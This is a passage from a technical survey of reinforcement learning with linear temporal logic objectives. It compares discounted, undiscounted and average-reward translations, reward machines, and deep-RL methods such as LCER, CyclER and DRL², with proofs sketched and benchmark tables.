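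4. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from each state, and chooses the actions with the highest upper bounds.

Once 2⁻ᵏ is below the true smallest probability, each stage returns a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, except with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Once 2⁻ᵏ is also below the gap between the best and the next-best deterministic memoryless policy, a policy that close must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every policy after some finite stage is optimal.

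In the waiting-room MDP with r = 0.9 and p = 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 4. A learner that doesn't know the gap must use a general lower bound, (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator of any action's probabilities. With four states, two actions and D = 10, this bound is about 10⁻²³, and 2⁻ᵏ falls below it only at stage 78. The required number of simulations is just as conservative, because at stage 4 with 10 per cent exploration, the proof allows for a transition that appears only once in about 10¹⁰ runs.

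The Python implementation includes practical adjustments, so the experiments do not test the proven sample sizes. Palasamudram and colleagues ran nine standard benchmarks ten times each, for up to 36 hours per run. In the median case, the policies' success probabilities settled at stage 2. In the dining philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16, so the learner had a good policy long before the bounds could confirm that it was good.

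### Q-learning without a discount

The staged algorithm stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. For a product with 75 states and four actions, that is up to 22,500 numbers, while a Q-learning table needs 300. Chang and Bansal (2026) proved in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that Q-learning with γ = 1 also converges to the correct probabilities if the MDP has no end component outside its terminal states. The learner fixes the value of goals at 1 and of other terminal states at 0, starts all other estimates at 0, and keeps trying every action with suitably decreasing learning rates.

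The proof uses the time until the run ends in place of a discount factor. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to termination from state s under any policy. Without end components, T(s) is finite, and its expected value after one step is at most T(s) − 1. If the error at every state is at most e · T(s), an exact Bellman update reduces it to at most e · (T(s) − 1). Each update thus multiplies the largest error relative to T by at most 1 − 1/T_max. In the waiting-room MDP, T_max is 1 + 1/p, so a small p slows learning, but the learner doesn't need p as an input.

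The assumption excludes the waiting room with p = 0, where the robot can stay forever. It also excludes the patrol product, even with a success state added, because the robot can push against the wall at (0,0) forever without accepting. Chang and Bansal reply that merging end components turns any MDP into one without them. But a model-free learner doesn't know which states to merge, and they call this the most pressing next step. They had to merge end components in three of their nine benchmarks before training.

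The experiments used two versions. One updates the value table after every step, and the other waits until the episode ends and then updates it in reverse order. The first update of an entry overwrites it completely, so in the reverse version a single successful episode can carry the value 1 from the goal back to the start. The results table shows the median number of samples needed to keep the error in the start state's value below 0.01, for six of the nine benchmarks.

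| Benchmark | True value | Reverse order | Step by step | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 2.8 × 10⁷ |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman (merged) | 0.551 | 10⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁷ | not reached |
| zeroconf (merged) | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | not reached |
| csma (merged) | 0.5 | 10⁷ | not reached | not reached |

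The large margins over the staged algorithm are weak evidence of the quality of the policies, since Chang and Bansal measured only the error in the value. Six of the nine benchmarks have a true value of 1, and a single lucky episode can produce that estimate. In zeroconf, the final error equals the true value, so the estimate apparently stayed at 0. In firewire, every episode reached the goal even though the agent chose its actions at random, which suggests that every policy succeeds there. Only pacman and csma required the learner to estimate a probability well away from 0 and 1. The staged algorithm also does extra work, because it computes bounds on the value as well as an estimate.

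### Discounting the formula instead

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) avoids the impossibility result by changing what the formula means. It adapts a logic by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and a formula assigns each run a value between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected value instead of the probability of satisfying the formula.

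If all operators share the same λ, a finite reward machine with discount factor λ gives every run a return exactly equal to the formula's value. The equality holds run by run, so it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The machine is built up from the parts of the formula, with steps counted from 0:

| Formula | Value of the run | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| F_λ a | λⁿ if a first holds at step n, 0 if it never does | 0 before the first a, then 1 − λ at every step |
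| G_λ ¬c | 1 − λⁿ if c first holds at step n, 1 if it never does | 1 − λ before the first c, then 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ | 1 − λ minus the reward for φ |
| X_λ φ | λ times the value of φ from the next step | 0, then the rewards for φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values | see below |

The machine for φ ∨ ψ runs the machines for φ and ψ and stores how far one's total reward is behind the other's. After n steps, the remaining rewards can add at most λⁿ, so once the gap reaches λⁿ, the machine can drop the part that is behind. While both parts earn the same rewards, any gap stays constant as λⁿ shrinks, so the machine can eventually drop one of them. Alur and colleagues use this to show that the machine needs only finitely many states.

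When a formula uses different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory. In one example, the agent spends a random number of steps in its first state, and the longer it spends there, the longer it should stay in the second, so it needs an unbounded counter. A learner can still find a nearly optimal policy from finitely many samples, because late steps have little effect on the value. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, ignoring everything after step 299 changes the value of any run by at most 0.05.

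In return, the user gives up the formula's original meaning. With λ = 0.99, the discounted version of the contradiction G p ∧ F ¬p has a value of almost 0.5 if p holds for 69 steps and then fails. In the waiting-room MDP with p = 0.01 and the same λ, jumping is now optimal for F_λ goal, although it fails one time in ten and waiting never fails.

The change is even greater for recurring tasks. The value of G_λ F_λ a is 1 minus the largest penalty for any stretch without a, where a stretch of m steps starting at step n has the penalty λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). Suppose a robot visits a every ten steps, starting at step 10. With λ = 0.99, its largest penalty is 0.096, for the ten steps before its first visit. If it stops visiting a for good after step 240, the penalty for the endless stretch that follows is 0.089. Its value is therefore the same as if it had continued forever, although it violates GF a.

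## Using long-run average reward instead

Unlike a discounted return, the limit-average reward gives no weight to any finite stretch of the run, which suits formulas such as GF a. If the rewards along a run are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, a policy's limit-average reward is

lim inf E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t] as t → ∞.

The lower limit (lim inf) gives a value even to policies whose average never settles. There is no discount factor to set.

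### Machines that read only labels

For F goal, Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine that gives 0 until the label "goal" appears and 1 at every step from then on. A run's average is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. For G ¬c, the machine gives 1 until c appears and 0 afterwards. Both are optimality-preserving translations, because they work for all transition probabilities. In the waiting-room MDP with r = 0.9, jumping earns 0.9, while waiting earns 1 for every positive p and 0 when p is 0. Waiting is therefore optimal exactly when p is positive, which no fixed discount factor could achieve.

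Recurring tasks are harder. A machine that gives 1 for each b has the same fault as a fixed reward for every acceptance, because it can favour a risky policy that sees b more often. Alur and colleagues prove that every machine that reads only labels makes such a mistake for GF b in some MDP. With all rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof has three steps:

1. A machine that reads b at every step eventually repeats a cycle of states, and so does a machine that never reads b. Only endless b's satisfy GF b, so every all-b cycle must have a higher average than every no-b cycle. There are finitely many such cycles, so the difference is always at least some D > 0.
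2. In a part of the machine that it cannot leave, choose a no-b cycle. Let the machine go round it m times, read one b, and return to the start of the cycle. Repeating this forever satisfies GF b, but if m is large enough, the average is at most D/2 above that of the no-b cycle.
3. Build an MDP with two actions. One leads to endless b's with a probability slightly below 1 and otherwise to a dead end. The other always leads to the sequence from step 2. The risky action has the higher expected average, although only the safe one satisfies GF b with probability 1.

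The machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot distinguish a very long wait for b from an endless one. A machine designed for a specific set of environment states might detect that the robot is on a loop that leads back to b. Alur and colleagues left open whether such a machine exists for every LTL formula.

### Why the reward needs memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it does, but first shows that a reward without memory is not enough. In the paper's petrol-station example, every policy that visits the station exactly once idles forever afterwards, so its average reward equals the reward for idling, and a car that never visits the station has the same average. No reward that depends only on the current move can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that counts visits can distinguish them by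 giving a reward of 1 at every step while the count is exactly one.

In this example, the automaton's state would supply the missing memory, but it would not be enough for the paper's other counterexample. That one amounts to a robot in a hall that must see c infinitely often. The robot can take a door, which leads with probability r to a room where c always holds and otherwise to a dead end. It can instead wait for a lift, which arrives with probability p at each step. Each ride passes c and returns the robot to the hall.

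If r is 1 and p is 0, only the door works, so staying in the room must earn more per step than waiting in the hall. If r is instead slightly below 1 and p slightly above 0, a robot that uses the lift spends almost all its time waiting, so its average is close to the reward for waiting. The door therefore still has the higher average, although only the lift satisfies the formula with probability 1. The paper proves this for rewards on the environment alone, but the argument also applies to the product, because the automaton's state stays the same during a long wait. The reward has to depend on whether the lift has ever come.

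### Committing to one loop

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. A reward of 1 for each step inside an accepting end component would still give the highest average reward to a patrol robot that pushes against the wall at (0,0) forever.

The paper avoids this by giving rewards only in simple accepting end components, which permit exactly one action in each state. A run that stays in such a component takes its accepting transitions infinitely often with probability 1, because the agent has no other choice. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find one, the designer picks a state with several permitted actions, keeps an action that starts a path to an accepting transition without returning to that state, and removes the state's other actions and everything that becomes unreachable. The designer repeats this until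 each state has one action.

For the patrol robot, one simple component has ten product states, which pair each of the five cells of row 2 with each of the two waiting states. In each state, a single command continues the round between a and b. The reward machine runs the automaton and gives 1 at every step in these ten states. If the robot uses a different command there, the machine enters a sink state and gives 0 forever. Without the sink, the robot could move back and forth between (1,2) and (2,2) while waiting for a, and earn 1 at every step without completing a round.

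Every run now has an average of 0 or 1, and the proof of correctness needs only two facts:

- A policy's average is never higher than its satisfaction probability, because almost every run with an average of 1 is accepted.
- For every policy, there is another whose average is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. It heads for a chosen simple component when it enters an accepting end component, and then follows the prescribed actions.

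The best average therefore equals the best satisfaction probability, and every policy that achieves this average is optimal for the formula. A policy whose average is within 0.05 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.05 of the best. The machine needs only one more state than the automaton, so the patrol product grows from 75 states to 100.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

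If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a list of the product transitions observed so far. It treats the list as complete, looks for simple accepting end components in it, and gives rewards accordingly. After the agent leaves a prescribed loop, the machine stops giving rewards until a transition that is not yet on the list occurs, which can happen only finitely often.

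In the hall, the machine gives no reward for waiting until the lift has come and returned. After that, waiting and riding form an accepting loop with a reward of 1 at every step. The long-run average reward for waiting is therefore 1 for every positive p and 0 when p is 0.

The machine can also reward an unsafe loop at first. In the version of the patrol grid where the robot can slide from the gap into c, the machine gives 1 for every step of the patrol until the first slide. The slide adds a transition that leads out of the loop, and in the trap the machine gives 0 forever. The robot's long-run average is therefore 0, which is right because the run violates the formula.

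The paper uses this machine to prove that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward. This is consistent with the negative result for GF b, because Alur and colleagues ruled out a single machine that reads only labels and works in every MDP. The new machine reads the environment's states and the agent's actions, and the designer needs a different one for each set of states and actions.

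The drawback is the machine's size. For the patrol robot, a designer who doesn't know which moves are possible must allow for 75 × 4 × 25 = 7,500 product transitions, and so for 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible lists. The software has to store only the current list, but the agent's policy depends on a state that includes that list. A tabular learner therefore needs new table entries each time it discovers a transition, and the list is empty again at the start of each episode. A designer could instead explore first and then build the small machine from the recorded transitions, but the rewards will be wrong if the exploration missed an important one.

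### Solving it as a sequence of discounted problems

The paper also gives a learning algorithm for limit-average reward that works in every finite MDP. At stage k, it calls a standard algorithm for discounted reward with these settings:

| Setting | Value at stage k |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γₖ | 1 − 1/k |
| Allowed error in the return, εₖ | 1/k |
| Allowed probability that the stage fails | 1/k² |

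As in the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. The other stages eventually return optimal policies, because 1 − γ times a policy's discounted return approaches its limit average as γ approaches 1. Let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best averages among deterministic memoryless policies. Once the approximation is accurate to Δ/4 for all of these policies and (1 − γₖ)εₖ is at most Δ/4, the returned policy's average is within 3Δ/4 of the best, so it is optimal. The argument would also work with a constant error ε, which would need fewer samples per stage. The argument requires a discounted algorithm that returns deterministic policies, since there are infinitely many randomized ones.

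In the waiting-room MDP with r = 0.9, the schedule passes the threshold for γ at stage 902 if p is 0.01 and at stage 90,002 if p is 0.0001. According to the paper, limit-average reward, like LTL, allows no guarantee after a finite number of samples. The paper contains no experiments, so how slow the method is in practice remains unknown.

The paper also suggests combining its translation with off-the-shelf algorithms for average reward. This is difficult because most such algorithms with convergence proofs assume either that every policy settles in a single recurrent class or that the agent can get from any state to any other. The sink state violates the second assumption because the agent can't leave it without a new episode.

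### Learning in a single lifetime

Resets are easy in a simulator but can be difficult or impossible for a physical system. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers continuing learning, in which the agent learns over one uninterrupted run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and gives complete proofs.

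An agent that is never reset must be able to recover from its mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. They also restrict the specification to absolute liveness properties, which are satisfiable and remain satisfied when any finite prefix is added to a satisfying word. A satisfiable LTL formula φ expresses such a property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ.

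| Formula | Absolute liveness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F a | yes | a still occurs after any prefix |
| GF a ∧ GF b | yes | a prefix does not affect what recurs |
| FG a | yes | a still holds forever after some point |
| a ∨ F b | no | a prefix without a can make the formula false |
| G ¬c | no | a prefix may contain c |

The patrol formula fails because of G ¬c. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a designer can replace any formula φ with F φ. For the patrol task, this gives GF a ∧ GF b ∧ FG ¬c, which a robot can satisfy even if it enters c any finite number of times. That may be acceptable if c marks a puddle but not if it marks a person.

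In a communicating MDP, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness formula is always 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy the formula at all, it can reach a suitable accepting component from any state, and nothing it did earlier matters.

### An action that resets the automaton

Even if the environment is communicating, the product may not be. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, an agent that commits to one half of the formula can never switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its start state and leaves the environment unchanged. This makes the product communicating, and it is sound because if the agent uses the action only finitely often, everything before the last use is a prefix.

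The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty of K for each reset of the automaton. Rewarding acceptance directly is safe under these assumptions. An optimal policy that eventually stops resetting must earn the same average reward wherever it settles, because otherwise the agent could move to where the average is higher. If this shared average is positive, the agent takes accepting transitions infinitely often wherever it settles.

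K must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Take FG a ∨ GF b, and suppose the agent can make b true at every tenth step forever, for an average reward of 0.1. It can also commit to FG a in a place where a lasts for only 100 steps, then reset and repeat. If each cycle consists of 100 accepting transitions and one reset, its average is (100 − K)/101. This cycle violates the formula but has the higher average unless K is at least 89.9. In general, K must exceed a threshold that depends on how rarely a memoryless policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often. This threshold is unknown during learning, so the scheme is faithful but not an optimality-preserving translation.

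The guarantee also covers only deterministic memoryless policies on the product. For FG a, an agent could stay at a for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. Its average reward tends to 1, the same as staying at a forever, but it violates the formula. The learning algorithm never produces such a policy, because the policy needs unlimited memory.

### Q-learning for averages

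The algorithm is differential Q-learning, by Wan, Naik and Sutton. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward and measures each reward against it. After action x leads from s to s′ with reward r, it computes an error d and makes two updates:

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, x)

Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + αd

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαd

Here α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. Subtracting r̄ keeps the estimates from growing forever, as discounting would.

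The convergence proof assumes a communicating MDP, suitably decreasing learning rates, and updates of all state-action pairs at comparable frequencies. It also assumes that the solution of the average-reward Bellman equation is unique up to a constant, which the automaton reset does not ensure. If the agent can satisfy FG a ∨ FG ¬a equally well in two separate loops, each has an average reward of 1, and switching between them incurs a penalty of at least K. The equation then allows a range of differences between the loops' values. Kazemi and colleagues cite later work by Wan and Sutton on a broader class of MDPs, which may close this gap.

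That class is the weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. For these MDPs, Kazemi and colleagues require a fairness specification such as GF a, which stays true when a finite prefix is added or deleted.

### Comparison with discounted methods

Kazemi and colleagues tested their average-reward method on ten communicating models against Q-learning with two discounted schemes: the success state of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first experiment, they never reset the environment. They drew 200 random combinations of parameters for each method and model, and trained for 10 million steps with each combination. On many models, the discounted schemes never found a policy that satisfied the specification with positive probability. On every model, the average-reward method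 found a policy that satisfied it with probability 1 for at least some combinations.

This supports the reset action more than it supports average reward. The discounted learners could not leave a trap in the automaton, even though software can reset an automaton without changing the environment. A fair test of discounted against average reward would give both kinds of learner the same reset action.

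In the second experiment, the discounted methods could use episodes, while the average-reward method still ran without them. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand and confirmed with a model checker that the policies were optimal. The table gives the mean training time in seconds over five runs.

| Model | Product states | Average reward | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
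|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

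The average-reward method was the fastest on three models, tied on one, and slower than at least one discounted method on six. On the two largest products it was the slowest, taking about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the fastest method. Its task was harder because it had to recover from its own mistakes. A reset penalty K of 1 was enough on eight models, but doublegrid used 2 and adverse used 150, so K needs tuning.

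### When to use average reward

The method of Kazemi and colleagues suits a system that runs continuously, can recover from any state, and has a task whose early failures don't count. A warehouse robot that must keep serving two stations is an example. The designer has no discount factor γ to tune, which helps because learning slows as γ approaches 1. K is the unknown parameter instead, but a large K is easier to choose than a γ very close to 1.

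If a mistake can be permanent, such as a fall into a hole, the MDP is not communicating and the method has no guarantee. The method also doesn't cover the patrol robot that must never enter c, even though the robot can leave c again. For such tasks, a designer who can reset the environment is better off with the ζ discount. The translation for all LTL formulas is mainly of theoretical interest unless the possible transitions are known. In that case the machine it produces is small and needs no ζ or K, but the only general learning algorithm for it still solves discounted problems.

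There are also fewer algorithms to choose from for average reward. Discounted Q-learning has many variants for large problems, but Kazemi and colleagues used tables in all their experiments and left function approximation, including neural networks, to future work.

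## Training neural-network policies in continuous spaces

A table with one entry per product state and action cannot hold the values for a robot whose position and velocity vary continuously. A designer could divide the state space into cells, but Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that coarse cells misrepresent the robot's dynamics and fine ones require much more computation for learning. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot often used in tests, can have 37 state variables, so even two cells per variable would give 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, cells. A neural network instead computes an action or a value directly from the state variables, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

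### Running the automaton beside the simulator

The automaton stays finite however large the environment is, so the training software can update the automaton's state from the labels as it does on a grid. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) note in *DeepLTL* that they never build the product explicitly. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this approach "on-the-fly".

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses thresholds to assign labels, defining a proposition as true when a smooth function g of the state is positive. For a speed limit, g could be the squared limit minus the squared speed. The software computes labels only at sampled moments, so a fast robot can cross a narrow forbidden strip undetected between two samples. In FlatWorld, a two-dimensional test environment with coloured regions, the agent moves up to 0.1 along each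 axis per step and could jump over anything thinner.

The network needs the automaton's state as an input, and there are several ways to supply it:

- A one-hot vector has one entry per automaton state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. A single network then shares what it learns about movement across all stages of the task.
- Separate networks, one per automaton state, keep the stages from interfering with each other, but each network has to learn to move by itself.
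- A learned embedding replaces the state's number with a vector that a second network computes, for instance from the labels that would lead to acceptance.

Encoding the automaton's state as a single number would be a poor choice, because this would represent state 2 as halfway between states 1 and 3. In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024), a policy given only the automaton's state, and not the robot's, solved none of the paper's tasks.

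A method must represent ε-actions alongside continuous actions, which are lists of numbers such as motor torques. Bagatella and colleagues keep each ε-action as a separate choice, as in the earlier products. Bozkurt and colleagues instead extend every action with one entry per automaton state. The robot moves and the automaton jumps in the same step, and the software ignores any jump the automaton does not allow. With a four-state automaton, the network for Ant has 37 + 4 = 41 inputs and 8 + 4 = 12 outputs.

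Hasanbeig and colleagues present their method, which uses the accepting-frontier reward, as the first model-free one for LTL in continuous state spaces. One of their case studies is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the deep learning agent DQN had failed to score any points. A human player already knows that keys open doors, and a formula can give the agent this kind of knowledge. On the benchmarks where a comparison was possible, they report needing about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches.

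### What the guarantees still cover

Hasanbeig and colleagues claim optimality only for finite MDPs and offer experiments for continuous ones, but part of the theory still holds in continuous spaces. With eventual discounting, a fixed policy's value times 1 − γ_B is at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − γ_B)O, where O is the average number of acceptances on failing runs. The proof by Voloshin and colleagues is based on counting acceptances and doesn't depend on the number of states, so the scaled value remains a usable estimate of the satisfaction probability if O is small.

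The designer loses any assurance about the best policy. O may have no upper limit across all policies, and training may stop at a poor policy. The policies the network can represent may not include a best one. In a variant of a toy problem from *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), a robot chooses its next position freely between 0 and 1 and must return to exactly 0.5 infinitely often. A policy that always outputs 0.5 succeeds, but many continuous learners add Gaussian noise to their actions, and with that noise the robot hits exactly 0.5 with probability 0. Propositions should therefore describe regions with some width.

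Most of the methods below also set γ to 1 between acceptances. The earlier warning about rejecting loops applies to these methods, because a network cannot keep the estimated values of those loops at 0.

### Why the first reward takes so long

In FlatWorld, Shah and colleagues ask the agent to keep visiting the red, green and yellow regions and never to enter the blue one. An agent rewarded only for acceptance learns nothing until it has visited all three regions without touching blue. If random movement has a one-in-ten chance of completing each of these three stages after completing the previous ones, the first reward arrives after about 1,000 episodes.

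Large alphabets make this worse. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a cart with a pole must obey a speed limit, return to a region repeatedly, and move the pole's tip through two heights. The automaton has only three states, but each has 64 transitions and only one transition gives a reward, so a task can be hard even when its automaton is small.

A second difficulty in continuous environments is that completing one stage can require hundreds of coordinated motor commands, and the automaton's state does not change while the robot is learning them. Remedies address either the number of stages or the distance within a stage.

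### Replaying each step under other automaton states

A simulator step shows what an action does to the robot. The automaton's response to any label is already known, so the software can reuse one step for several automaton states. Voloshin and colleagues call this LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER).

Suppose that the patrol robot reaches b before it has ever been to a, and then successfully moves west out of b's cell.

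| Automaton state assumed | Next automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| waiting for a (actual) | waiting for a | 0 |
| waiting for b | waiting for a | 1 |
| trap | trap | 0 |

The real step gets no reward, but from the copy in the second row the learner learns that leaving b is rewarded once it has visited a. It can learn a complete round from episodes that each contain only part of one. QRM does the same for reward machines by updating every machine state at once. LCER, as Bagatella and colleagues describe it, draws the assumed automaton state at random for each copy.

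Every copy obeys the true dynamics of the product, so the method leaves the optimum unchanged. But some copies describe situations that never arise. For example, when a robot is inside a forbidden region, the automaton must be in its trap state, but the software may also store copies in which the automaton has recorded no violation. These copies are harmless in a table, where each entry is separate, but a network interpolates between them and the real states. Bagatella and colleagues found LCER less effective in their continuous tests.

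The copies also suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. An on-policy algorithm assumes that the current policy chose every action, but the policy might have chosen a different action under another automaton state. Voloshin and colleagues did test a policy-gradient version, but it needs special handling of the replayed data.

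LCER helps most when the agent can easily reach all the relevant places and the automaton is the only source of difficulty. Bagatella and colleagues found that it worked particularly well on FG a, where one premature ε-action ruins an episode. In a task that required visiting several zones in order, LCER did not help when the last zone was far away, because copying steps cannot take the agent anywhere new. When they moved the zones close to the start, LCER performed as well as their own method.

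### Paying for progress along a cycle

CyclER, the method of Shah and colleagues, rewards the agent for intermediate stages. Before training, a depth-first search lists every path without detours through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, or from one accepting state to the next. Each transition on a path of n transitions gives a reward of 1/n.

The software chooses a path only after the run. In one example, the FlatWorld agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. The automaton has three accepting paths, two of which require the agent to be in several regions at once.

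| Accepting path | Payment for red | Payment for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, green and yellow together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, then green and yellow together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER assigns rewards according to the last row because it has the highest total. This choice matters because the regions do not overlap, which makes the other two paths impossible. CyclER can determine this without a map.

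The agent receives reward for each transition only once between acceptances. Without this rule, it could repeat a non-accepting loop that shares a transition with an accepting cycle and collect reward forever. The policy takes the record of transitions already used as part of its input, which avoids the problem caused by the hidden frontier list.

The rewards between two acceptances always sum to exactly 1, since that stretch must contain a complete path, so successful runs receive the same reward as before. A failing run can receive at most one extra unit, for the progress it makes after its last acceptance. The possible loss in satisfaction probability therefore rises only from (1 − γ_B)O to (1 − γ_B)(O + 1). Shah and colleagues prove a similar result, assuming that failing runs stop accepting within a common bound M. For M = 10 and a loss of at most 0.05, their formula requires a γ_B of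 about 0.9953.

The payments still arrive only when the automaton moves. For FG x, which has a single step, CyclER gives the same reward as before. Shah and colleagues therefore add a graded version. Each proposition gets a measure of how nearly true it is, such as the negative distance to a region, and the agent receives the increase in this measure for the next transition on the path. (Their printed formula grants this only on the step that takes the transition, which contradicts their explanation.)

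The proof does not cover the graded version, which can reward the wrong policy. The increases along a leg add up to the distance covered, so a patrol between distant places earns more reward than one between neighbouring places. Suppose a and b are 40 per cent of the greatest possible distance apart in a safe room, and the full distance apart in a risky room. Each round then earns 0.4 in the safe room and 1 in the risky one. If the robot survives the trip to the risky room only half the time, going there still earns 0.5 per round on average, so the agent chooses the risky room when γ_B is close to 1.

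Shah and colleagues tested PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, in three continuous environments. In Zones, a robot with distance sensors must keep visiting four coloured areas. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The agents usually also received a second reward unrelated to the formula. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run for the best policies.

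| Environment | CyclER | LCER | LCER without the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Zones | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Buttons | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

In the paper's cleanest comparison, CyclER without the second reward averaged 2.2 visits in FlatWorld, while LCER averaged 0.8. The LCER agent sometimes completed a round and then turned back without starting another. CyclER also learned faster on an easier two-region FlatWorld task that LCER could solve. However, an on-policy algorithm puts LCER at a disadvantage, and two visits in a finite run are weak evidence that the robot would continue forever. The Zones and Buttons experiments used the graded version, so the proof does not apply to their results.

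The search for paths can also require a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues noticed no slowdown, but they warn that formulas with many cycles may cause one.

### Estimating what each automaton state is worth

Bagatella and colleagues use potential-based shaping, with a potential that changes during training. Their method, DRL² (Directed Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic), treats the automaton as if it changed state by itself at random. It estimates the probability of each transition, calculates how much reward each state would lead to, and gives the agent extra reward for moving to more valuable states.

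At first, the method assumes that each state's possible successors are equally likely. This is far too optimistic for a robot that needs hundreds of steps to change the automaton's state, but it spreads the value of acceptance to every state before the agent has earned any reward. In the patrol automaton, each waiting state can stay, move on or enter the trap, with probability 1/3 each. If A is the value of waiting for a and B the value of waiting for b, then with γ_B = 0.99

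A = (A + B)/3 and B = (B + 1 + 0.99A)/3,

which gives A = 0.33 and B = 0.66. The trap is worth 0.

| Move | Reward for acceptance | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change while waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waiting for a to waiting for b | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| waiting for b to waiting for a (accepting) | 1 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| waiting for a to trap | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| waiting for b to trap | 0 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

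The agent now learns from its first visit to *a* and from its first mistake. During training, the software counts the transitions that occur and updates the probabilities. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, the standard Bayesian choice for unknown probabilities, with a weight equivalent to 1,000 observations per state in the small tests and 100,000 in the continuous ones. With counts alone, every state would have value 0 until the agent met the acceptance condition by chance.

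The method also needs a trap, a state from which acceptance cannot be reached. Without one, all automaton states would have the same value of 1/(1 − γ_B), and the shaping reward would vanish until the first acceptance. If the automaton has no trap, Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary one that every state might enter. The agent never enters it, so the estimated probability of entering it falls towards 0.

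They prove that the shaping preserves the optimum if the product of the discounts tends to 0 along the run. With no discount between acceptances, the product tends to 0 only on runs that accept infinitely often. They acknowledge that the condition can fail in random environments with a trap, which can have serious consequences. Suppose the patrol robot must first pass a gate that drops it into c with probability 0.2, and can patrol safely forever once it gets through. In 2,000-step episodes, it completes so many rounds after the gate that the estimated value of "waiting for a" eventually reaches about 89.

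- If the robot goes through the gate, it earns 0.8 × 100 for acceptances on average and loses 89 through shaping, for a total of −9.
- If it stays at the start forever, it earns 0 and loses nothing.

The robot that maximises the shaped reward never moves. Using a discount slightly below 1 at all the other steps, in both the return and the shaping reward, removes the problem. Waiting then also loses 89 in total, which restores the original ranking. The implementer should also take the discount from the transition. Bagatella and colleagues' printed formula uses the discount of the state the automaton enters, while their return uses that of the state it leaves, so the terms do not cancel exactly.

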